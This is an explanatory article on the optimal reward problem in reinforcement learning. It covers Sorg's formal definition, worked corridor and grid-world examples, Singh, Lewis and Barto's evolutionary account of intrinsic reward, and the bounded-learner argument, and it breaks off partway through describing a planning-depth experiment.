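# The optimal reward problem: choosing a learner's reward to serve the designer's objective

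## What is the optimal reward problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. The program's behaviour depends heavily on what its designer chooses to reward and by how much. The optimal reward problem is to find, for a given learning program in a given environment, the reward that leads to the behaviour the designer would rate highest. Designers usually reward exactly the outcome they want, but a different reward will often serve them better when the program is limited in how far ahead it can plan or how fast it can learn.

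Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto posed the problem in 2009, with natural selection as the designer. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, recast it for an engineer who builds a single artificial learner. The *designer* is whoever chooses the reward, and the *learner* is the system that learns or plans in order to collect it. Most of the literature calls the learner the agent.

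### How a reinforcement learner works

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes a loop between a learner and its environment. At each time step the learner receives a *state*, a description of its situation, and chooses an *action*. One step later it receives a *reward*, a single number, and enters a new state. The learner chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in every state.

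For example, suppose a learner starts in cell 0 of a corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. It can move left or right, but moving left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. The run ends when it enters cell 3. The state is the cell number. This is a small *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model for such problems, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

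A learner works to maximise its *return*, the reward it accumulates over time. The return can be a plain sum, an average per step, or a discounted sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if it arrives on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite and makes an early reward worth more than a late one, a difference that matters even in a world of only four cells.

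The *value* of a state is the return a learner can expect from that state onward under a given policy. Under the best possible policy, the value of a state equals, for the best available action, the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. This consistency condition is called the Bellman optimality equation. If entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives a reward, then cell 2 has a value of 1, cell 1 a value of 0.9 and cell 0 a value of 0.81. A learner that has these values hardly needs to plan ahead, because it can find the best action by comparing its next moves.

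The values are hard to compute. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that the fastest computers would take thousands of years to solve the Bellman equation for it, so practical learners approximate the solution.

One common approximation is *Q-learning*. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and action, of the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves optimally afterwards. After a step from s to s′ that brought reward r, it adjusts one entry:

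Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how much the entry changes. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it acts at random so that it keeps exploring. Under this rule, information about reward spreads slowly. Suppose every entry in the corridor starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first arrival in cell 3 raises the entry for moving right from cell 2 to 0.1 and leaves everything else at 0. On the next run, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 raises the entry for that move to 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. The entry for moving right from cell 0 rises only after that.

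Other learners plan. They have a model of the environment, either built in or learned from experience, and work out the consequences of their actions before they act. *Planning depth* is the number of steps they look ahead. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, define a planner of depth d by a recursion:

Q_d(s, a) = the expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q_{d−1}(s′, a′) ], with Q₀ = 0

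At depth 0 every action scores 0, so the planner, which breaks ties at random, acts randomly. At depth 1 it considers only the next reward. As the depth grows without limit, the recursion becomes the Bellman equation and the planner becomes optimal to the extent that its model is correct.

### One reward function, two jobs

In the conventional setting, a single reward function has two roles. People use it to judge the learner, so a higher return means a better program. The learner's algorithm also takes it as input, so changing the reward changes the behaviour. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, call these roles evaluation and guidance. Separate functions can fill them. The *objective reward* expresses what the designer wants and is used to judge the learner, while the *learner's reward* goes into the algorithm. Sorg and colleagues call this separation "breaking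 the confound", and they concede that it adds a second function to choose and complicates the design process.

The usual diagram of the loop makes this freedom easy to miss because it shows the reward coming from the environment. Sorg points out that the world rarely contains a critic who hands out the right numbers. Designers build the component that computes the reward, so they could build it differently. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the learner because a learner must not be able to change at will what defines its task. That is compatible with Sorg's point, since the designer can still change the reward.

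The textbook and the dissertation seem to disagree about whether designers should use this freedom in chess. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them and still lose the game. They would put knowledge about how to win in the program's initial policy or initial value estimates. Sorg observes that a win is a very sparse signal, so planning for it takes a lot of computation and learning from it is difficult. Rewarding the capture of the opposing queen as well might therefore help.

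I think the gap is narrower than it looks: the textbook's warning is about well-meant extras that nobody has checked against the real goal.

Under the definition of the optimal reward problem, a reward for queens qualifies only if a chess program given that reward wins more games. Late in their book, Sutton and Barto accept this principle, writing that a learner's goal should not always be the same as its designer's.

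### The formal statement

Sorg's definition starts from the *history* h, the complete, ordered record of the learner's observations and actions. The environment M gives the probability of each next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The learner G gives the probability of each action, given the history so far. Because the definition uses histories instead of states, it covers learners that cannot observe the full state.

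G(R) is the learner with reward function R plugged in. A Q-learning program with fixed settings of α, γ and ε is one such G: swap R for another function and the code stays the same while the behaviour changes. When G(R) acts in M, chance plays a part, so the pair produces a probability distribution over histories, which Sorg writes M⟨G(R)⟩. The designer scores each history by its objective return U(h), obtained by adding up the objective reward along the way as a sum, an average or a discounted sum. Last comes the *reward space* 𝓡, the set of reward functions among which the designer searches. The optimal reward function is then

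R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[ U(h) | h ∼ M⟨G(R)⟩ ]

where E stands for the expected value and "arg max" for the candidate that makes it largest. In procedural terms: plug in a candidate, let the learner run, score the history by the objective, repeat often enough to get a reliable average, and keep the candidate with the best average.

R appears in this formula only inside the learner, and the score U uses only the objective reward. A candidate reward therefore doesn't score higher just because it gives the learner more reward. Because h is the whole history, mistakes made early in learning also affect the score, unless the objective return ignores them.

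Which reward is optimal depends on the environment, the learner and the designer's objective. A different environment or learner gives a different distribution over histories, and a different objective gives the same histories different scores, so any of these changes can make a different reward optimal. Bratman and colleagues stress the learner because other approaches to reward design mostly work from the environment and the designer's goals and leave out the learner's limitations. The optimal reward also depends on the set of rewards being searched. The set of all functions from histories to numbers is far too large to search, so designers search a restricted family, and R* is only the best member of that family.

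The definition comes with a guarantee. Write V(R) for the expected value in the formula, the average objective return that the designer gets from candidate R. Since R* maximises V over the reward space, V(R*) ≥ V(R) for every R in it. Suppose that the objective reward, R_O, is one of the candidates. Then the inequality holds for R_O in particular:

V(R*) ≥ V(R_O)

The optimal reward serves the designer at least as well as the objective reward does. The proof does not depend on the learner or the environment. Sorg notes that the result also holds when the designer and the learner calculate return differently, as when a designer who cares about the undiscounted total uses a Q-learner that discounts.

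This guarantee is weak, though. The two sides are equal whenever the learner already behaves optimally with the objective as its reward. The inequality also applies only to the exact maximiser. A designer who estimates V from a few runs may pick a candidate that scored well by chance, and do worse than with the objective itself.

### The corridor worked through

Suppose the designer's objective assigns 1 to entering cell 3 and 0 to everything else, with a discount factor of 0.9 so that arriving sooner scores higher. Without discounting, every learner that eventually reached cell 3 would score 1. The learner is a depth-1 planner that breaks ties at random.

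Give it the objective as its reward. In cell 2 it compares 1 for going right with 0 for going left, and goes right. In cells 0 and 1 neither move pays anything on the next step, so it tosses a coin. Write T₀, T₁ and T₂ for the average number of steps still needed from each cell:

T₂ = 1
T₁ = 1 + ½T₀ + ½T₂
T₀ = 1 + ½T₀ + ½T₁

The last line simplifies to T₀ = 2 + T₁. Substituting this and T₂ = 1 into the middle line gives T₁ = 2.5 + ½T₁, so T₁ = 5 and T₀ = 7. The learner needs seven steps on average to walk a distance of three.

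If the learner's reward is instead the number of the cell it enters, going right always gives a higher reward on the next step than going left. The learner therefore goes straight to cell 3 in three steps, the fewest possible. The designer still cares only about cell 3. The rewards for cells 1 and 2 are there to guide a learner that can plan only one step ahead.

A different supplement does harm. Suppose the designer keeps the objective and adds a reward of 2 for entering cell 1, to encourage the learner to set off. From cell 0 the learner moves right and collects the 2. In cell 1 neither move earns a reward, so it chooses between them with equal probability. If it moves to cell 2, it compares 1 for finishing with 2 for turning back, so it turns back and never finishes.

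With these three candidates as the reward space, the expected objective returns are 0.58 for the objective itself, 0.81 for the cell numbers and 0 for the objective with its supplement. R* is the cell-number reward. That holds for a planner of depth 1. The ranking changes with the depth, as a few more lines of the same arithmetic show, if the learner also discounts at 0.9:

| Steps the learner looks ahead | Objective as reward | Number of the cell entered | Objective plus 2 for cell 1 |
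|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | never arrives |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | never arrives |
| 3 | 3 | never arrives | never arrives |

*Average number of steps from cell 0 to cell 3.*

A learner that looks three steps ahead needs only the objective as its reward. From cell 0 it can find the reward at the end of the corridor, worth 0.81 after discounting, and it goes straight there. It needs discounting because otherwise, in cell 2, stepping back and returning would be worth as much as finishing at once. The learner would then choose between them at random and take five steps on average. Sorg uses discounting in his limited-depth planners for this reason, even when the designer's return is undiscounted.

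The bottom entry for the cell-number reward shows that the reward that was perfect for the short-sighted planner ruins the far-sighted one. In cell 2, finishing gives a reward of 3 and ends the run. Stepping back to cell 1, returning to cell 2 and then finishing gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.23. So the learner steps back, and it does so again each time it returns to cell 2 because the calculation is the same.

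### Worms, fish and a deadline

Sorg found the same sensitivity in a program that learns from experience. His Q-learner moved around a 6-by-6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. Eating a worm was easy. To eat a fish, the learner had to pick up a worm, carry it past some barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. Under the objective, eating a worm was worth 0.04 and eating a fish was worth 1. Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of three conditions: having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and having just eaten neither.

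Sorg varied the length of the learner's life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best reward at each length by brute force. For comparison, he used the objective reward plus the best constant for each length. Adding a constant keeps the designer's ranking of fish over worms but affects how the learner explores early on.

The learner needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With the best reward, it ate worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps and fished in lifetimes of 26,000 or more. With the objective as its reward, it switched to fishing only at around 40,000. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favored eating worms and penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preferences, because a learner that took up fishing would have run out of time to benefit from it. Beyond 26,000 steps, the best reward favored eating fish and heavily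 penalized eating worms, which kept the learner from eating its bait.

A deadline can count as part of the environment or as part of the designer's return, so this experiment covers both dependences. To test the third, Sorg varied ε, which sets how often the learner acts at random. The more often it did so, the more often it ate the bait on the way, and the longer its life had to be before fishing became worth rewarding. The evidence is limited because the experiment used one small grid and the search covered a coarse set of values. Sorg also says that adding constants is not the only way to change the reward while preserving the designer's ranking. A better rescaling of the objective might have closed some of the gap, but it would not explain why the best reward sometimes reversed the ranking.

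### What the designer has to know

The optimal reward problem assumes that the designer knows the objective and can score a history by it. Sorg acknowledges this assumption and gives an example of how it fails. Someone building a self-driving car would penalise crashes and reward arrival, but might not know whether to penalise speeding or frequent lane changes as well. The car may well drive on the shoulder because nobody thought to rule it out. Preference elicitation tries to find out what people want by asking them questions, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from their behaviour. Bratman and colleagues distinguish both from the optimal reward problem, which starts with a known objective.

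To estimate V for a single candidate reward, the designer must run the learner through its whole history, usually many times, either in the real environment or in an accurate enough simulation. This is easy in the corridor but much harder on a public road. If the designer can measure only a proxy for the objective, the formula will give the best reward for the proxy.

The designer may know things that the learner does not. Sorg assumes for convenience that the objective depends only on what the learner can observe, but adds that the problem does not require this. Suppose a designer judges a cleaning robot by dirt that its sensors cannot detect. The designer can still score each history and search for the best reward among those the robot can compute. But the objective reward is no longer among them, so the guarantee does not apply and the designer has to use a different reward.

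## Where do rewards come from, on Singh, Lewis and Barto's account?

Animals also learn from reward, and Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed that natural selection determined what they find rewarding. In their account, evolution takes the designer's place in the optimal reward problem. The objective is reproductive success, and over many generations evolution adjusts the reward function that animals are born with.

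Singh, Lewis and Barto started from a gap in reinforcement-learning theory. Its algorithms accept any bounded reward function and work the same way wherever the rewards come from. This makes the theory general enough to cover both an animal that eats to reduce its hunger and one that works for electrical stimulation of its brain, but it also means the theory cannot explain why food is rewarding in the first place.

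The standard diagram shows reward arriving from the environment, which is especially misleading for animals. When an animal eats a berry, its nervous system produces a signal whose strength depends on how hungry the animal is. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world around the animal, and an internal environment, which consists of the parts of the animal's body outside its learning system, including whatever computes the reward. All reward then comes from the internal environment, where evolution can alter it. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, a later restatement, Barto, Singh and Lewis clarify the terms by calling the berry a reward and the nervous system's signal a reward signal.

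Psychologists call a reward *primary* if evolution built it in, and *secondary*, or conditioned, if the animal learned to value it because it predicts a primary reward, as when a tone regularly precedes food. In a reinforcement learner, the reward function supplies the primary reward and the learned values serve as secondary reward. In the corridor described earlier, entering cell 2 earns nothing under the objective, but the learner comes to value cell 2 because it is next to cell 3.

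There are thus two searches, one inside the other. Evolution searches for a reward function that works well across the environments a species may encounter. Each animal searches during its life for values that suit its own environment. For example, berries may be good to eat everywhere, but each animal has to learn where the bushes are.

The formal definition matches Sorg's, given earlier, with two differences. A *fitness function*, which scores a whole life, replaces the objective return, and the average covers a *distribution of environments* as well as the chance events of a life. As before, the optimal reward cannot do worse than a reward that copies fitness, if the reward space includes one. Whether it does better depends on the case, so Singh and colleagues built two cases and searched for the best reward in each.

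### Hungry-Thirsty

Both experiments use a 6-by-6 grid. Barriers with gaps divide it into four 3-by-3 areas. The learner uses Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, and its initial estimates are random numbers between −0.001 and 0.001. Its moves sometimes fail and leave it where it is.

In Hungry-Thirsty, one corner always has food and another always has water. The two corners stay fixed during a lifetime of 75,000 steps but vary between lifetimes. Eating relieves hunger for one step. After the learner drinks, its thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. A thirsty learner cannot eat. Fitness increases by 1 on each step the learner is not hungry, and drinking does not directly add to it.

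Each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues evaluated 3,240 of these functions. For each one, they simulated lifetimes in randomly drawn environments and averaged the fitness. They repeated this for a coarse set of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best average.

They compared three classes of reward:

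- A *simple fitness-based* reward gives a positive number when the learner is not hungry and 0 otherwise.
- A *fitness-based* reward also depends only on hunger, but it can use any two numbers.
- An unconstrained reward can depend on thirst as well.

Many of the unconstrained rewards produced more fitness than any fitness-based reward. The best of them gave −0.05 when the learner was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 0.5 when it was neither, and 1.0 when it was only thirsty. That last combination occurs only if thirst returns just as the learner eats.

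The learner is hungry almost all the time, so the two negative numbers matter most. Drinking raises a hungry learner's reward from −0.05 to −0.01 a step. Singh and colleagues call this difference of 0.04 the thirst penalty. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties did well, with a peak at 0.04. Some other rewards kept the learner free of thirst for far more of its life, but they made this so attractive that the learner did not eat often enough.

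The penalty probably helps because reward information spreads slowly in Q-learning, as we saw in the corridor. If only food earns a reward, Q-learning has to pass the value of a meal back along the whole route from the food to the water. The signal is also noisy, because food and water are at least five steps apart even when they are in neighbouring corners. A learner that goes straight from the water to the food therefore arrives before thirst returns at most 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With a thirst penalty, the learner sees the benefit of drinking on the next step.

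The reward function contains no information about where the food and water are. Each learner discovered their locations itself and settled into going back and forth between the two corners.

### Why a small penalty for ordinary steps helps

The best simple fitness-based reward did very poorly, and the likely reason has more to do with exploration than with thirst. Suppose the learner's estimates all start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each hungry step earns −0.01. The first time the learner tries a move, its estimate for that move falls to −0.001. The moves it has not tried from that cell are still at 0, so it tries one of them on its next visit. Researchers call initial estimates *optimistic* when they are higher than the returns the learner goes on to experience, and this optimism makes a learner explore systematically.

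A reward of 0 for hungry steps produces no such fall. Until the learner first eats, it chooses actions based on tiny random differences among its initial estimates, apart from an occasional random action. Singh and colleagues say this is presumably why the simple fitness-based rewards failed.

A designer could get the same exploration by raising the initial estimates instead of changing the reward. The simple class's poor performance is therefore weak evidence for rewarding anything other than fitness. The best fitness-based reward is a fairer comparison because it can already penalise ordinary steps. The best unconstrained reward beat it too, with highly significant differences in fitness (p < 10⁻⁵ in paired tests).

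### Monkeys, puzzles and boxes

Thirst is a bodily need, so it is not very surprising that relieving it is rewarding. Some animals also work hard at things that meet no such need. Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would spend hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Rats will cross an electrified grid to explore a new space. Psychologists call the motivation to do something for its own sake *intrinsic* and the motivation to do it for a specific outcome, such as food, *extrinsic*.

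Clark Hull's influential older drive theory traced all motivation to bodily needs, either directly or through learning, which would make curiosity a secondary reward. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 journal paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues review the evidence against this view. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Secondary rewards also lose their power unless they continue to be paired with the primary rewards they predict, whereas the opportunity to explore keeps its power without such pairing. Singh and his colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards are primary and that evolution built them in, presumably because exploring and playing had helped ancestors reproduce.

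They looked for a reward of this kind in Boxes, their second experiment of 2009. Two boxes stand in randomly chosen corners of the same grid. When the learner opens a closed box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The learner can eat the food only during the half-open step, after which the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step and then contains food again. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and relieves hunger for one step. The 54,000 candidate rewards could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes.

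Singh and colleagues ran the experiment under two conditions. In the *constant* condition, the learner lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step* condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first 10,000. That foodless period is an extreme version of childhood, when nothing the learner does can add to its fitness yet.

The 2010 paper lists the best reward found in each condition:

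| Learner's situation | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |

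*Reward per step. The best fitness-based rewards were 0.7 when fed and −0.005 when hungry (constant), and 0.5 and −0.01 (step).*

In the step condition, the best reward penalised the learner less while a box was half-open (−0.01) than in other hungry states (−0.05). This difference was enough to make the learner practise opening boxes during the 10,000 steps without food. When food appeared, it had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. A learner with the best fitness-based reward still had to discover that opening boxes led to food, so its fitness rose slowly at first.

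The rewards in the first two rows of the table also encourage the learner to go straight from one box to the other. A meal earns more if the other box is still open, which is likely only if the learner has just come from there. With the best reward, the learner ran back and forth and ate from both boxes. With the best fitness-based reward, it mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. With some other rewards, the learner kept both boxes open even more of the time but often neglected to eat.

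Singh and colleagues expected the effect of rewarding play to be more striking in the step condition. The learner's behaviour matched this expectation, but in the table, opening a box earns a clearly positive reward only in the constant condition. A large reward for opening might be risky in the step condition because the learner has 10,000 steps to get used to opening boxes without eating, though Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

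### A difference of degree

The 2010 paper adds an experiment with a different kind of learner. A bird lives on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are three corridors, and a worm is hidden at the end of one of them. The bird cannot see the worm until it reaches the worm's cell. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird learns a model of the environment from experience and plans with it at every step. But the model treats the current observation as a full description of the state, so it keeps no record of which corridors the bird has recently checked.

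Each candidate reward combined two weighted terms, one for the bird having just eaten and one for taking an action it had not taken recently in its current state. The second term equals 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. Singh and colleagues searched over the weights and averaged the results over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each.

When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate 1.1 worms on average. After its first worm, its model predicted more food in the same place, so the bird stayed there. The next worm was always somewhere else and remained there until the bird ate it. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5 worms. With the best reward, which put a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating, the bird ate 408.7 worms.

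Singh and colleagues emphasise that the best reward did more than 370 times as well as the reward for eating. It also beat the random bird, a more demanding comparison, by a factor of nearly seven. This search also shows that a useful reward can depend on the learner's own history. The objects in an environment change from one life to the next, but members of a species have much the same internal environment, so evolution can reliably attach rewards to it. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why typical intrinsic rewards involve novelty and surprise.

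Their main conclusion from these results is that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree. Sex leads more directly to reproductive success than childhood play does, but evolution made both rewarding for the same reason, which is that they predict reproductive success. On this view, the rewards people call extrinsic have a short and obvious connection to fitness, and the connection gets longer and less obvious as rewards become more intrinsic.

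The two 2009 experiments do not fit this scale well. Singh and colleagues labelled the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. But a learner that opens a box can eat on the next step, while one that drinks has to cross the grid before it can eat. At least in the constant condition, opening a box is the more direct route to fitness. The labels seem to come from what drinking and playing mean to people, and the paper does not provide a measure of directness to use instead. The experiments still support the weaker claim that one selection process can produce both kinds of reward.

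### Evolved rewards in biology and economics

The idea of evolving what a learner finds rewarding is older than the 2009 paper. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could take place with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated populations in which evolution set the starting weights of each organism's two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the organism's situation. Populations that both evolved and learned survived better than populations that did only one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this work but object that it evolved secondary rewards directly and had no theoretical framework.

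Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking why people care about food and sex for their own sake if descendants are what counts in evolution. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, answer that evolution cannot give people an accurate understanding of how the world works. Someone who had that understanding would do best to care only about descendants, but anyone else benefits from caring about some of the steps that lead to them.

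Their model contains a single decision, such as whether to eat something. Eating leads to success (surviving long enough to reproduce) with probability p, and abstaining leads to success with probability q. The person sees noisy signals of p and q and turns them into estimates. Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and let δ be the person's estimate of it. Success is worth 1 to the person, and the act of eating is worth an additional y, which evolution can set. The person eats if y + δ > 0. The best y satisfies

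E[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0

The person should be undecided exactly when the evidence, read correctly, favours neither option. If the person does read it correctly at that point, the best y is 0 and eating needs no reward of its own.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the person observes it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but the person's signal of q is an uninformative random number between 0 and 1. The person takes both signals at face value. When the two look equal, eating is really the better choice by 1/6 on average, because the person tends to overestimate the safety of going without. The best y is 1/3. The success rates work out to 50% for a person with no taste for eating as such, 52.5% for a person with the best y, and 55.6% for one who knows q. A liking for food thus makes up for a little under half of the loss from the useless signal.

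The example also shows, more clearly than the grid experiments, that the best reward for an action corrects the person's error about the action's value, and only where the decision is close, rather than measuring the value itself. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an animal needs no separate reward for courtship if it enjoys sex and knows what leads to it. They explain temptation with the same reasoning. People may misjudge the value of a meal in front of them differently from the value of a hunting trip, and a single fixed liking for meat cannot correct both errors. Evolution can do better by making it unpleasant to leave an available meal uneaten, which is why a bowl of cashews is harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

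Their model doesn't include learning. An earlier argument by the economist Arthur Robson, which they summarise, is closer to Singh and colleagues' account. An animal that must find out which foods are good for it cannot learn much by counting its descendants, because it has too few. Rewards for nutrients give it more to learn from. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, later used the same design approach to explain why people regularly choose things as if they would enjoy them more than they do. They argue that evolution may have separated the utility that drives choices from the utility that people experience because this improves decisions over time.

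### Habituation and comparison

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to study two familiar causes of discontent. People get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with some standard. The learner's reward in their simulations is a weighted sum of three parts:

w₁ r + w₂ [ r − Q(s, a) ] + w₃ [ r − ρ ]

The first part is the objective reward r. The second subtracts what the learner expected from that action, so an expected reward counts for less. The third subtracts an aspiration level ρ. Dubey and colleagues searched for the three weights and the ρ that gave Q-learners the highest total objective reward.

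Learners with the added parts learned faster and collected more objective reward in a wide range of environments, especially where rewards were rare or changed over time. They were also less happy, if happiness means the learner's own moment-to-moment reward, as Dubey and colleagues assume in order to explore the question. The advantage disappeared when the aspiration level was too high. It also disappeared when many options were nearly alike, and the learners then remained dissatisfied without doing better.

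They found that comparison helps by encouraging exploration. Part of this is another form of the optimism effect from Hungry-Thirsty. Subtracting ρ from every reward makes ordinary outcomes negative, so untried actions look better to the learner than ones it has tried. A learner whose initial estimates were already high might gain less from comparing. The expectation term, however, changes as the learner learns, so no fixed adjustment to the initial estimates could reproduce it.

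### From grids to animals

The grid experiments show that a reward that departs from fitness can produce more fitness than rewarding fitness directly when the learner's life is short or its model is wrong. One clear example is enough to prove that this can happen. But several features of the experiments limit their value as evidence about whether animals acquired their rewards this way.

The definition deliberately leaves the search process open. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on a list, whereas evolution makes small changes to existing animals and can get stuck at a reward function that no small change improves. The economists' model has a single peak, so a series of small changes to y will reach the best value. The narrow range of useful thirst penalties suggests that a gradual search might be harder in Hungry-Thirsty, where four numbers have to fit together.

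The experimenters also determined what the search could find. It produced an interest in boxes only because they had let the reward depend on whether the boxes were open. They chose the candidate values after some experience with the environment, and they set the probability that a box closes so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the best route between boxes is usually shorter. These choices are acceptable in an illustration, which is what they call the experiments, but they mean that the results cannot indicate how often such opportunities arise in nature.

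The definition holds the learner fixed, but evolution can alter the learner as well as the reward. An animal with higher initial estimates would need less reward for exploring, and a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked would hardly need a reward for novelty. In the simulation in *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits*, optimistic exploration is itself an evolved trait. Samuelson and Swinkels answer this objection best. They let evolution choose the rule by which people interpret evidence, and show that if one rule has to serve many situations, even the best rule leaves errors for rewards to correct. They add that large brains need a lot of resources, and that a taste for carrots is far easier to evolve than an understanding of vitamin A.

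To apply the definition to a real species, we would need to know its fitness function, the range of environments in which it evolved and how it learns. Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, observe that researchers have yet to establish a general relationship between the strength of a reward and fitness. They try to infer this relationship for a predator by assuming that the predator and its prey have reached a stable balance. Without such constraints, the account is hard to refute, because for almost any reward someone can imagine a past environment in which it would have been useful.

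Experiments on animals can test the division between primary and secondary reward more directly. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) reviews a study by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a visual cue preceded sugar water. The experimenters then paired the sugar water with a chemical that made the rats ill. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, although it now predicted a drink they had reason to avoid. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become rewarding in itself, which would mean that animals add to their reward functions during their lives.

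A Q-learner would do much the same for a while, because its stored estimates do not change when food loses its value until it experiences the consequences again. The rats' behaviour is therefore compatible with a fixed primary reward. Rigoli's other process, in which an individual adopts the goals it sees others pursuing, is harder to reconcile with a reward function that is complete at birth. The 2010 definition could accommodate this process because it lets reward depend on everything the learner has observed. Evolution would then select a rule for acquiring rewards from others. The grid experiments did not test this, because each learner had no others to imitate.

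## Why can a different reward serve the designer better?

The bird that kept no record of which corridors it had checked ate hundreds of times more worms when its reward favoured novelty. Sorg and colleagues think that in cases like this, the changed reward makes up for something the learner cannot do. A learner is *bounded* if limits on its computation, memory, model or learning time keep it from behaving optimally. A reward *mitigates* those limits if it recovers some of the performance the learner loses to them.

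A different reward can serve the designer better because the designer doesn't need the learner to be good at maximising its reward. The designer only needs a reward that this particular learner, with its weaknesses, will pursue in a way that serves the objective. Changing the reward doesn't remove those weaknesses. As Sorg points out, a learner that is bad at maximising the objective will generally be bad at maximising other rewards too. A planner that looks one step ahead, for example, still looks one step ahead after its reward changes. But in the corridor, rewarding cell numbers gave the learner a useful signal within the one step it could see.

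If this is right, a designer should start by identifying the learner's weakness, then choose a reward that compensates for it. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead needs rewards within those steps, while a learner whose model is wrong in some states may need a reward that discourages visiting them.

### Bounded and unbounded learners

Besides its reward, a learner has many other settings, such as its learning rate, its planning depth, the way it represents states and even the algorithm it runs. Computing time and memory restrict the designer to some of the possible settings. Sorg compares this designer with an imaginary one who has no such restrictions and can use any rule at all for turning a history and a reward function into actions. Each designer can either use the objective as the reward or search for a better one, which gives four learners:

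| | Settings the designer can afford | Any settings at all |
|---|---|---|
| Objective as the reward | A | B |
| Best reward in the reward space | C | D |

*Each letter stands for the best learner of its kind, judged by the designer's objective.*

V(A), V(B), V(C) and V(D) are the expected objective returns from learners A, B, C and D. Because the reward space includes the objective, the designer of C can choose any combination available to the designer of A, so V(C) ≥ V(A). The same reasoning gives V(B) ≥ V(A), V(D) ≥ V(B) and V(D) ≥ V(C).

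It also turns out that B and D are equally good. Whatever reward D has, its behaviour amounts to some rule for choosing actions given the history. With no restrictions on settings, the designer of B can pick a learner that follows exactly this rule when its reward is the objective. B therefore does at least as well as D, and

V(A) ≤ V(C) ≤ V(D) = V(B)

Changing the reward can help the designer only if the learner is bounded. The gain is at most V(B) − V(A), the value the designer loses because of the learner's limits. A better reward recovers V(C) − V(A) of that loss.

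The proof allows V(C) to equal V(A), in which case there is no mitigation. Whether C is strictly better depends on the learner and the environment, so Sorg and colleagues tested this with experiments. Whether a learner counts as unbounded also depends on the environment, since planning eight steps ahead is plenty in a nine-cell grid but very little in chess.

### Limited planning depth

The first experiment reused the bird's 3-by-3 grid, but the bird could now see the worm from anywhere. It learned a model by counting what followed each action, and used that model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. The longest trip between two worm sites is six moves. Eating takes a seventh step and the reward registers on the eighth, so a bird that looks eight steps ahead can plan its next meal from any cell.

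For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on the two terms from the hidden-worm experiment, eating and novelty. They then compared the best reward with the objective over 200,000 steps, averaging the results over 200 runs.

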